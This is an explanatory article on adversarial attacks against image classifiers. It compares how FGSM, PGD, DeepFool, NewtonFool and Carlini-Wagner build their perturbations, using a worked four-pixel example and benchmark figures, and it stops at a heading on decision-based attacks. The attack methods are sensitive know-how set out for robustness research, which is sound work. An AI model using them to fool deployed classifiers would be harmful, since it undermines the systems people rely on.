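# Gradient-based, decision-based and universal adversarial attacks: how their perturbations differ and why some are hard to tell apart

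## Adversarial perturbations and the ways of sorting attacks

An adversarial attack adds a small change to an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The usual setting is image recognition, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after slight shifts in the pixel values. The *perturbation* is the attacked image minus the original, pixel by pixel. The classifier under attack is the *victim model*.

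In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004 or earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them with gradients, for neural networks as well as linear models. Many more methods followed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks.

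A defender may want to know which attack produced a given image. In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) train a second network, an *attack classifier*, to identify the attack from the attacked image. They argue that knowing an attacker's abilities allows countermeasures outside the victim model, which may well stay vulnerable. How accurate the classifier can be depends on how each attack builds its perturbation.

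### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier computes a *score*, or logit, for each possible class, and the *label* is the class with the highest score. Most networks also pass the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they serve as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

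The *loss* is a single number, computed from the scores, that is large when the model does badly on the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that label. It is near zero when the probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combines the two in one formula, in which the attacker picks the perturbation that maximises the loss and the trainer picks the weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

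An attacker with access to the network can compute the *input gradient*, the derivative of the loss (or of a score) with respect to every pixel, to find out which way to adjust the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. This takes little computation because backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives for training, can also compute these.

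A model with four pixels and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. With two classes only the difference between their scores matters, so one score is enough:

s(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1.8

The label is A when the score s is positive and B when it is negative. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5 has a score of 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, so its label is A. An attack succeeds if it lowers the score by more than 1.2.

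For two classes the softmax reduces to the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives A a probability of about 0.77 and a loss of about 0.26. The input gradient of that loss is roughly (−0.69, −0.23, −0.23, −0.23), which is the list of weights, (3, 1, 1, 1), multiplied by −0.23. Darkening any pixel raises the loss, and darkening the first pixel raises it three times as fast as darkening any other. The gradient's direction is the same everywhere in a linear model like this one, whereas in a deep network it changes from image to image.

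### The decision boundary and two measures of size

Input space has one axis per pixel, so an image is a point and a perturbation is an arrow from one point to another. The *decision boundary* is the surface where the victim model's label changes. For the four-pixel model, it is the flat set of images with s(x) = 0. The *boundary normal* is the direction at right angles to that surface, which here is again (3, 1, 1, 1). Moving parallel to the boundary doesn't change the score. For example, brightening the first pixel by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.3 clearly changes the image but leaves the score at exactly 1.2.

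Deep networks have curved boundaries, and one class can border on many others. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) handles this by approximating the network as linear near the current image. The current label's region then becomes a polyhedron, and each face separates that label from one rival class. The normal of a face is the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the current label's score. The normal at one image need not resemble the normal at the next.

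How far the grey image lies from the boundary depends on the *norm*, the measure of perturbation size. The L2 norm is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. For a linear model Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary under either norm:

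- L2: −s · w / (sum of squared weights) = −(1.2/12) · (3, 1, 1, 1) = (−0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1)
- L-infinity: −s · sign(w) / (sum of absolute weights) = −(1.2/6) · (1, 1, 1, 1) = (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2)

Both perturbations lower the score by exactly 1.2, and pushing either slightly further flips the label. The first follows the normal and has an L2 length of about 0.35, compared with 0.4 for the second. The second changes no pixel by more than 0.2, while the first changes pixels by up to 0.3. Each is therefore smaller than the other under its own norm, and their patterns are visibly different.

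The L-infinity case also helps explain why imperceptible changes are enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, then changing every input by ε in the right direction moves the score by εmn. Here that is 0.2 × 1.5 × 4 = 1.2. With 40,000 pixels and the same average weight, a change of 0.00002 per pixel would move the score by the same amount, and that is far less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Random noise of that size would mostly cancel out. However, a small norm may not always mean an invisible change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

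### What the attacker can see

Ambati and colleagues sort attacks into three families: gradient-based, decision-based and universal. These families are based on two different principles.

"Gradient-based" and "decision-based" describe the attacker's access to the victim model. In NIST's definitions, a *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A *black-box* attacker has little or none, and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Brendel and colleagues find such terms too vague and prefer to name the information that an attack uses:

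- A *gradient-based attack* computes the derivative of the victim model's output or loss with respect to the input, which normally takes white-box access.
- A *score-based attack* uses the scores or probabilities.
- A *decision-based attack* uses only the label that the victim model returns.
- A *transfer-based attack* works on a substitute model that the attacker has trained, in the hope that the perturbation will fool the real one too.

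The four-pixel model illustrates how much an attacker can learn from each kind of access. A gradient-based attacker can read the direction (3, 1, 1, 1) directly from the gradient. A score-based attacker can work it out from five queries, one with the grey image and four with copies that each have a different pixel brightened by 0.1. If brightening a pixel raises the score from 1.2 to 1.5, the weight on that pixel must be 3. A decision-based attacker who sends the same five images gets the label "A" every time and learns almost nothing about the direction. That attacker must first find an image that the model labels B, however different it is from the grey one.

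### How many images one perturbation serves

"Universal" describes a perturbation's scope. A *universal perturbation* is one fixed pattern meant to fool the victim model on most inputs, whereas an ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) sets two conditions: the perturbation's norm must not exceed a limit ξ, and it must change the label on at least a share 1 − δ of images. The definition does not specify what access the attacker has to the model.

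In practice, most universal attacks are also gradient-based. The method in that paper, usually called UAP, builds its pattern from DeepFool steps, so it needs gradients throughout. NIST lists universal attacks under white-box evasion. Ambati and colleagues mark both universal attacks in their dataset, UAP and UAN, as white-box; UAN trains a generative network to produce the pattern. The need for gradients is easy to overlook because the attacker uses them only to make the pattern, and can then apply it to a new image with a single addition.

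Ambati and colleagues recognise the overlap in their formal definitions, which treat gradient access, score access and scope as separate yes-or-no choices, so one attack can belong to several families. Their dataset nevertheless assigns each of its 13 attacks to a single family. UAP counts only as universal, so an attack classifier that labelled it "gradient-based" would be marked wrong even though the label is true. A smaller flaw is that the summary table in *PRAT* marks three attacks that add noise or blur as gradient-based, although the same table lists them as black-box and the text groups them, more sensibly, with the decision-based attacks.

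### Fixed budget or smallest change

Neither access nor scope captures what an attack is trying to optimise. Cinà and colleagues describe every attack as a compromise between two aims, a confident misclassification and a small perturbation, and distinguish two ways of settling it. Writing x for the image and δ for the perturbation:

- A *fixed-budget attack* does as much damage as it can within a set size: maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
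- A *minimum-norm attack* looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x).

*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) also distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which constrain the size of the perturbation, from minimum-norm attacks, which minimize it. The survey treats this distinction as separate from the attacker's information and the scope of the perturbation.

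On the grey image, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 darkens every pixel by 0.3. The score falls by 1.8, to −0.6, well inside B. A minimum-norm attacker lowers the score only to just below zero. The first attacker chose the size of the perturbation in advance and would have used the same size on an image much closer to the boundary, whereas the size of the second attacker's perturbation depends on the distance to the boundary.

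A fixed-budget attack tests the victim model at one perturbation size, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. From the sizes of these perturbations, an evaluator can work out the model's accuracy at any budget, an advantage that *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) stresses.

Attacks with the same access to the model can differ in whether they work within a set perturbation budget or seek the perturbation with the smallest norm. A chart in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) sorts attacks by both access and aim. It includes white-box attacks of both kinds, as well as the Square Attack, a black-box attack that works within a budget. Decision-based attacks tend to be minimum-norm. They commonly start from an image that the model already misclassifies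 and move it towards the original, so they have no set budget to fill. For that reason, *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, leaves them out of its comparison across budgets.

The table classifies six attacks, in their original form, by all three distinctions. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and Mądry and colleagues adopted projected gradient descent (PGD) as their standard attack.

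| Attack | Information used | Images per perturbation | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient | One | Fixed budget |
| PGD | Gradient | One | Fixed budget |
| DeepFool | Gradient | One | Smallest change |
| Carlini-Wagner | Gradient | One | Smallest change |
| Boundary Attack | Label only | One | Smallest change |
| UAP | Gradient | Most images | Fixed budget |

UAP fits its last entry loosely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cap the norm and state that they are not looking for the smallest universal perturbation. But their algorithm stops once it fools a target share of the images, and each step solves a small minimum-norm problem.

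A fixed-budget attack can also serve as a minimum-norm attack if it is run repeatedly with different budgets. Cinà and colleagues do this in their benchmark, doubling the budget after a failure, halving it after a success, and then narrowing the gap by binary search. Brendel and colleagues similarly ran FGSM with the smallest ε that worked on each image. FGSM at one fixed ε and FGSM tuned to each image produce perturbations of quite different sizes, so an attack's name does not fully determine what an attack classifier will receive.

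*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that picks robust models for time-series data, groups attacks in a way that closely matches the last column. It puts FGSM with three related iterative attacks, and DeepFool with the Boundary Attack and ElasticNet, another minimum-norm method. It calls the first group "iteration-based", although FGSM takes a single step. Access to the model doesn't explain the groups either, because DeepFool uses gradients and the Boundary Attack does not. Every member does fit a division between attacks that work within a perturbation budget and attacks that seek the smallest change. However, the match is suggestive at best, because the researchers chose the groups themselves rather than finding them with a classifier.

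### The puzzle

When Ambati and colleagues trained a classifier to identify their 13 attacks, it recognised universal perturbations easily but confused DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool (another gradient-based attack) with one another, and the Boundary Attack overlapped the most with other attacks. Access to the victim model does not predict which attacks are hard to tell apart, since the Boundary Attack resembles gradient-based attacks without ever computing a gradient, and UAP is easy to distinguish from DeepFool even though it consists of DeepFool steps. Scope might explain why universal perturbations are easy to recognise, and DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack all search for the smallest change. But two attacks with the same aim can still leave different patterns in the pixels, so the explanation has to come from the perturbations themselves.

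## Gradient-based attacks: filling a fixed budget or seeking the smallest change

The common gradient-based attacks differ in which output of the victim model they differentiate, how many steps they take and when they stop. Those choices determine the perturbation's size, direction and spread over the pixels.

### FGSM: the best single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) rests on two assumptions. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, and the loss is close to linear for changes that small. With g for the input gradient of the loss L at the image x:

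L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel has its own term in this sum, and the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. A term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows. The best perturbation is therefore:

δ = ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived it from this linear approximation, point out that it is exact for logistic regression, where no other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more. To push the image towards a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes that version, δ = −ε · sign(∇L(x, t)), as a single step of gradient descent.

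The four-pixel model is a logistic regression, so FGSM is exact there. With ε = 0.3, it gives the same result for the grey image as the fixed-budget example above: a perturbation of −(0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and a score of −0.6. The linear formula gets the direction right but underestimates the rise in the loss. It predicts a rise from 0.26 to 0.68, but the loss reaches 1.04 because it curves upwards as the score falls.

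The first pixel has three times the influence of any other but still changes by the same amount, because the sign function discards the size of each gradient entry. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that ε is both the limit on each pixel's change and the size of that change. A histogram of an FGSM perturbation would show two spikes, at −ε and +ε, with little between them.

There are two exceptions. Implementations clip the attacked image to the valid range, so a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 even when ε is 0.3. And a pixel whose derivative is exactly zero does not move. Zero derivatives are rare in ordinary networks, but Carlini and Wagner found that they are the norm in networks trained with defensive distillation. This defence makes the model so confident that its gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

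The spikes come from the L-infinity norm, not from the fixed budget. Under an L2 limit, the best linear step is ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which keeps the gradient's proportions. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the technical report for a widely used attack library, also calls this version FGSM. On the grey image, an L2 budget of 0.6 gives a perturbation of roughly −(0.52, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) and a score of −0.88. This perturbation has the same L2 length as the FGSM perturbation above but looks quite different.

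### BIM and PGD: many steps with a projection

In a deep network the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide further away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the model on every image, however large they made ε. The basic iterative method (BIM) deals with this by taking small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x

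xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here y is the correct label, and the projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity limit, Π clips each pixel to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Under an L2 limit, Π multiplies any perturbation δ longer than ε by ε / ‖δ‖₂.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within the budget. The toolbox report names the projection as the main difference between PGD and BIM, but its BIM also projects, and is PGD with the L-infinity norm and no random start. Taking more steps does not guarantee finding the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Silva and Najafirad describe this maximisation problem as too hard to solve exactly by standard methods, so these attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage.

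In the four-pixel model the gradient has the same signs at every input, so with enough steps PGD ends at −(0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), just like FGSM. In a deep network a pixel's derivative can change sign between steps. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that moves up three times and down twice ends at 2/255, a quarter of the budget. Without a random start, the changes are whole multiples of α unless clipping alters them. A random start shifts each pixel by its own amount, so values between those multiples also become possible. A pixel of the grey image that starts at +0.2 needs five steps of 0.1 to reach −0.3, and is at −0.1 if the attack stops after three. Pixels whose derivative keeps the same sign still reach ±ε given enough steps, and the projection keeps them there. A PGD perturbation therefore tends to have many values at ±ε and others spread between these limits, in proportions that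 depend on α, the number of steps and the victim model.

Both attacks usually end well past the decision boundary because they try to increase the cross-entropy loss, which keeps rising after the label has changed. The grey image needed a change of 0.2 per pixel to cross the boundary, and a budget of 0.3 allows 50% more than that. Confidence figures from Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this also happens in real networks. With ε = 0.25 on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, their network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%. An image just across a boundary between two classes would get a confidence of about 50%. The remaining 10.6% of images kept their correct label even though FGSM used the whole budget on them.

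Some implementations remove this excess. The version in *Foolbox* (2017), another attack library, computes the gradient once and then looks for the smallest ε that works. The toolbox report describes an option that increases ε in equal steps. With steps of 0.03, it would succeed on the grey image at the seventh attempt, where ε = 0.21 and the score is −0.06. These perturbations still have spikes at ±ε, but ε differs from image to image.

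### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

As Cinà and colleagues note, gradient descent cannot work directly on a minimum-norm attack's condition that the label must change, because a label jumps from one class to another and so has no useful derivative. DeepFool gets round the problem by solving its linear approximation of the victim model exactly, and repeating from the new point. With two classes and a single score f, each step is:

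rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

This is the formula for the shortest way to a flat boundary, with the local gradient in place of the fixed weights. With more classes the attack must also decide which boundary to aim for:

1. For each rival class k, compute the score gap f′ₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_y(xᵢ), where y is now the model's original label, and the gap's gradient w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_y(xᵢ).
2. Estimate the distance to each boundary as |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂, and choose the class l with the smallest distance.
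3. Add the step rᵢ = (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₂²) · w′ₗ.
4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.
5. Multiply the sum of the steps by 1 + η.

The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. A class that trails the top score by 1 with a gradient of length 2 is 0.5 away, while one that trails by 1.5 with a gradient of length 5 is only 0.3 away.

Step 5, the overshoot, lengthens the perturbation slightly, because the attack aims for the boundary itself and often lands on it without crossing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the overshoot, η, to 0.02 in their experiments. On the grey image, DeepFool reaches the L2 minimum, −(0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), in a single step, and the score is then exactly zero. The overshoot changes the perturbation to −(0.306, 0.102, 0.102, 0.102) and the score to −0.024. In a linear model, the final perturbation is therefore 2% longer than the minimum.

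Curvature can also make the perturbation larger than necessary. DeepFool is a greedy method, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it need not find the smallest perturbation. Take a model with two inputs, where u and v are the changes to them and the label changes when the score f = 1 − u − v² reaches zero. At the original point the gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool changes only the first input and reaches the boundary at (1, 0), a distance of 1. The point (0.5, 0.71) is also on the boundary, but only 0.87 away. DeepFool misses it because the gradient at the starting point is zero for the second input. The attack also stops as soon as the label changes, so it doesn't go on to look for a smaller perturbation.

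Limits on pixel values also affect the perturbation's direction. The original pseudocode has no clipping, whereas the toolbox version clips after every step. An image with pixels (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) also has a score of 1.2, but its first pixel can fall by only 0.1. The clipped attack then takes many steps and ends close to −(0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which is the smallest valid change but is not parallel to the boundary normal. In pictures with large black or white areas, even a perfect minimum-norm attack would often have to change the image in a direction that isn't parallel to the normal.

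### NewtonFool: lowering one probability

NewtonFool comes from Jang, Wu and Jha (2017), in *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. It works on F_y, the probability that the victim model gives to its original label after the softmax, and tries to bring it down to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A class with a probability below 1/K cannot be the label, since some other class must be above it. As the toolbox report gives it, each step d is:

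t = min{ η · ‖x‖₂ · ‖∇F_y‖₂ , F_y − 1/K }

d = −t · ∇F_y / ‖∇F_y‖₂²

The second term in the braces gives the full step to 1/K on a linear approximation, which is DeepFool's two-class formula with F_y − 1/K as the score. The first term prevents any step from being longer than η times the length of the image. (This η is a tuning parameter and has nothing to do with DeepFool's overshoot.)

For the grey image, F_y is 0.77, K is 2 and ‖x‖₂ is 1. With η = 0.1, the cap limits each of the first three steps to length 0.1, and each lowers the score by 0.346. The fourth step is uncapped and lands within 0.001 of the boundary. The total perturbation is −(0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to three decimal places, the same as DeepFool's before the overshoot.

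With more than two classes, NewtonFool and DeepFool can move in different directions. NewtonFool uses the gradient of F_y, which combines the directions towards all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities, whereas DeepFool follows one rival at a time. If a single rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, the directions almost coincide. The attacks also have different stopping points. With ten classes, NewtonFool's target probability for the original class is 0.1, but a strong rival can take over the label while that probability is still close to 0.5. The toolbox pseudocode runs for a set number of steps and doesn't check whether the label has changed, so it can continue well past the boundary. This fits the claim by Jang and colleagues that their attack greatly reduces the model's confidence. NewtonFool therefore takes steps like those of a minimum-norm attack, but its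 final perturbation may be much larger than the minimum.

### Carlini-Wagner: trading size against success

Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with a penalty, so that ordinary optimisation can handle both aims at once:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( Z_y(x′) − max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ y}, −κ )

Z stands for the raw scores before the softmax, and y for the original label. In this untargeted form, the penalty f is positive while y has the highest score and falls to zero when another class ties with it. The original attack targets a chosen class t, and its penalty is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds t's score.

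They compared seven penalties on MNIST. In the easiest setting, using the score difference gave an average perturbation length of 1.94, compared with 2.46 for cross-entropy. They attribute the difference to c, which has to balance the size term and the penalty along the whole path. The gradient of the cross-entropy penalty was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the closest misclassified one, so no single c could suit both. Raw scores change much more steadily. On the straight line from an image to its attacked version, the target score was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This gives some support to using simple linear examples as a guide to small perturbations, although a score can be linear along one path while the boundary curves elsewhere.

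To keep the pixels in range, the attack optimises a new variable w for each pixel instead of the pixel itself:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. The change of variable makes pixels near black or white move more slowly. A pixel with value p moves 2p(1 − p) times as fast as w, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.095 for one at 0.95. This shouldn't affect a fully converged result, but it can affect one that stops early.

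**The constant c.** For the grey image, while the score is positive, the sum of the two terms is smallest at δ = −(c/2) · (3, 1, 1, 1), which gives a score of 1.2 − 6c. With c = 0.1, the perturbation is −(0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and the score is still 0.6, so the attack fails. With c = 0.2, the perturbation is −(0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.346 and reaches the boundary. A larger c gives the same perturbation after full convergence, because the penalty cannot fall below zero when κ = 0.

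A large c makes it harder to converge on the smallest perturbation. If c is 2 and the attacker uses plain gradient descent on δ with a step size of 0.01, the first perturbation to cross the boundary is 14% longer than the minimum. The size term then shrinks it to within about 1% of the minimum before it crosses back. The effect is worse in a deep network, where the early steps move in whichever direction lowers the penalty fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search can settle on a more distant part of the boundary. On MNIST, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but produced larger perturbations.

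Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of penalties, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of what the best c could achieve, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. They also suggest restarting from random points near the image to avoid poor local solutions. In the two-input example above, a small random shift in v would let the attack find the closer point.

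A positive confidence κ requires the rival class to lead by κ, which lengthens the perturbation. With κ = 0.6, the grey image needs the perturbation −(0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), of length 0.52. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero in their main comparisons and raised it to create confident examples that also fool a different network. An attacker who wants examples that transfer between networks therefore has a reason to use a positive κ, even though the perturbation is then no longer minimum-norm.

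Image files store brightness in whole levels, so the optimised pixel values must be rounded. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with ε = 0.1, but that it sometimes undid their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. When it did, they repaired the attack by altering one pixel value at a time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their untargeted perturbations had an average length of 0.32. Spread evenly over an image's 268,203 colour values, that is 0.0006 per value, or about a sixth of one brightness level. Much of the pattern in a saved file may therefore come from the rounding.

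The toolbox report also describes a Carlini-Wagner attack for the L-infinity norm that keeps the change to each pixel within a set ε. This makes it a fixed-budget attack despite its name, and the report notes that it differs from the original.

### The outputs side by side

The table collects the results for the grey image.

| Attack | Perturbation | Score after | L2 length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
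| FGSM or converged PGD, ε = 0.3 | −(0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.6 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| L2 version of FGSM, budget 0.6 | −(0.52, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | −0.88 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| DeepFool before overshoot | −(0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.346 | 0.300 |
| DeepFool with overshoot | −(0.306, 0.102, 0.102, 0.102) | −0.024 | 0.353 | 0.306 |
| NewtonFool, η = 0.1 | −(0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | about 0 | 0.346 | 0.300 |
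| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0, converged | −(0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.346 | 0.300 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.6 | −(0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | −0.6 | 0.520 | 0.450 |

The FGSM and DeepFool perturbations here are 30 degrees apart. For a linear model, the cosine of this angle is ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂), where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, and here it is 0.87. The angle would be about 37 degrees for a large image whose gradient entries followed a bell curve centred on zero, and wider if a few pixels dominated the gradient.

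In a linear model, the L2 version of FGSM perturbs the input in exactly the same direction as DeepFool, even though FGSM fills a fixed budget and DeepFool seeks the smallest change. The norm determines the direction of the perturbation, and the aim affects only its length. Comparisons of "FGSM" with "DeepFool" usually change both the norm and the aim, so a difference between their outputs may come from the norm.

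### Perturbation sizes in the original papers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image. For a small network on MNIST, this ratio averaged 0.20 with DeepFool and 1.0 with FGSM. For the much larger GoogLeNet on ImageNet, it averaged 0.0019 with DeepFool and about 25 times as much, 0.047, with FGSM.

Part of the gap comes from the setup of the comparison. It used the L2 norm, while FGSM is designed for L-infinity. When both attacks were measured by L-infinity on four smaller networks, the gap shrank to a factor of two to three. FGSM also used a single ε for each dataset, the smallest that fooled the model on 90% of the images, so images close to the boundary received larger perturbations than they needed.

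Extra training on FGSM images raised one network's error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 11.5% to 21.2%, while extra training on DeepFool images lowered it slightly, to 11.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the increase to FGSM's overly large perturbations. To check this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and the network became less robust.

Carlini and Wagner then found shorter perturbations than DeepFool's on all three datasets. The figures are average L2 lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

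| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner figure comes from attacking towards every wrong class and keeping the result for the easiest one, which takes much more computation than one run of DeepFool. Even so, DeepFool's perturbations were not minimal, as they were up to five times as long as others that also worked.

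Carlini and Wagner's attack had a less clear advantage under the L-infinity norm. For FGSM and its iterative version, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. On MNIST the averages were 0.22 for FGSM, 0.14 for the iterative version and 0.13 for their own attack. On CIFAR-10 the iterative version did best, with 0.0078 against their 0.0092, although they claimed to find closer examples on every dataset and under every norm. On ImageNet, all three attacks averaged 0.004 when any wrong label would do. That is one brightness level, the smallest change an image file can hold. An FGSM perturbation of that size has an L2 length of about 2, more than six times the 0.32 reported for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

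These results are a weak basis for ranking the attacks, because researchers chose their own victim models, parameters and implementations, and most compared attacks at only one or a few perturbation sizes. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that the better attack can depend on the size chosen. On CIFAR-10, a variant of BIM with momentum succeeded more often than BIM at smaller sizes, but BIM succeeded more often at sizes beyond the point where their success curves crossed, just short of 100%.

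### How near the attacks come to the minimum

Nobody knows the true minimum for a deep network, so the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues uses a stand-in. For each image it takes the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. An attack's *optimality* is 100% if it matches this best result on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀, the size that is just enough for the best result to fool the model on all images. In between, it depends on how far below ε₀ the perturbations are:

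optimality = sum of (ε₀ − attack's size) / sum of (ε₀ − best size)

Both sums run over the images that the model classified correctly, and a perturbation larger than ε₀ counts as zero. The percentages are easy to misread. If the hardest image requires a perturbation of size 1 and a typical one requires 0.1, an attack that uses 0.4 on typical images has an optimality of about 67%, although its perturbations are four times as large as necessary.

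Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the victim model per image. Fixed-budget attacks ran with the doubling-and-halving budget search, so their results do not reflect their usual output at a single fixed budget. The table gives the optimality for the L2 norm on two CIFAR-10 models, with the range across implementations. The hardened model was trained on attacked images.

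| Attack | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 93–98% | 96–97% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 65–96% | 69–96% |
| PGD with budget search | 51–96% | 29–95% |
| BIM with budget search | 34–97% | 24–95% |
| DeepFool | 48–67% | 48–50% |
| FGSM with budget search | 44–46% | 36% |

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) introduced DDN, the top-ranked L2 attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DDN controls the direction of a step separately from the size of the perturbation, so a very small or very large gradient doesn't disrupt the search. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient in some similar way, and that none of the top-ranked ones keeps a fixed step size. They did not test NewtonFool.

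The best Carlini-Wagner implementations come close to the best known result, even though the benchmark cut their usual number of steps to fit the limit. DeepFool does not come close, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed that its perturbations were good approximations of the minimum. On the hardened model, it was nearer to FGSM than to Carlini-Wagner. Under the L-infinity norm, it averaged 47% over five models, below the 63% of FGSM with a budget search. DeepFool probably does worse because it stops the first time it crosses the decision boundary. On the ordinary model, the *Foolbox* version used about 80 passes in each direction, while DDN used 1,000 and could keep shrinking a perturbation that already worked.

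The worst case was a model whose defence makes gradients misleading. On that model, the *Foolbox* version of DeepFool changed the label of every image, but its optimality was 0.9%, so nearly all of its perturbations were far larger than necessary. "Minimum-norm" describes what an attack aims for. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner agree exactly in the four-pixel model, but on a real network they can produce perturbations of quite different lengths. Any explanation of why attack classifiers confuse the two has to account for this.

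The choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. On the ordinary model, Carlini-Wagner had an optimality of 96% in one library and 65% in another, slightly below DeepFool's best. On ImageNet, two implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had optimalities of 36% and 96% under the L2 norm. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the weaker one maximised cross-entropy, while the stronger one used a ratio of score differences. An attack classifier trained on only one implementation may therefore have learned that implementation's settings as well as the attack.

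## Decision-based attacks: added noise and walks along the boundary

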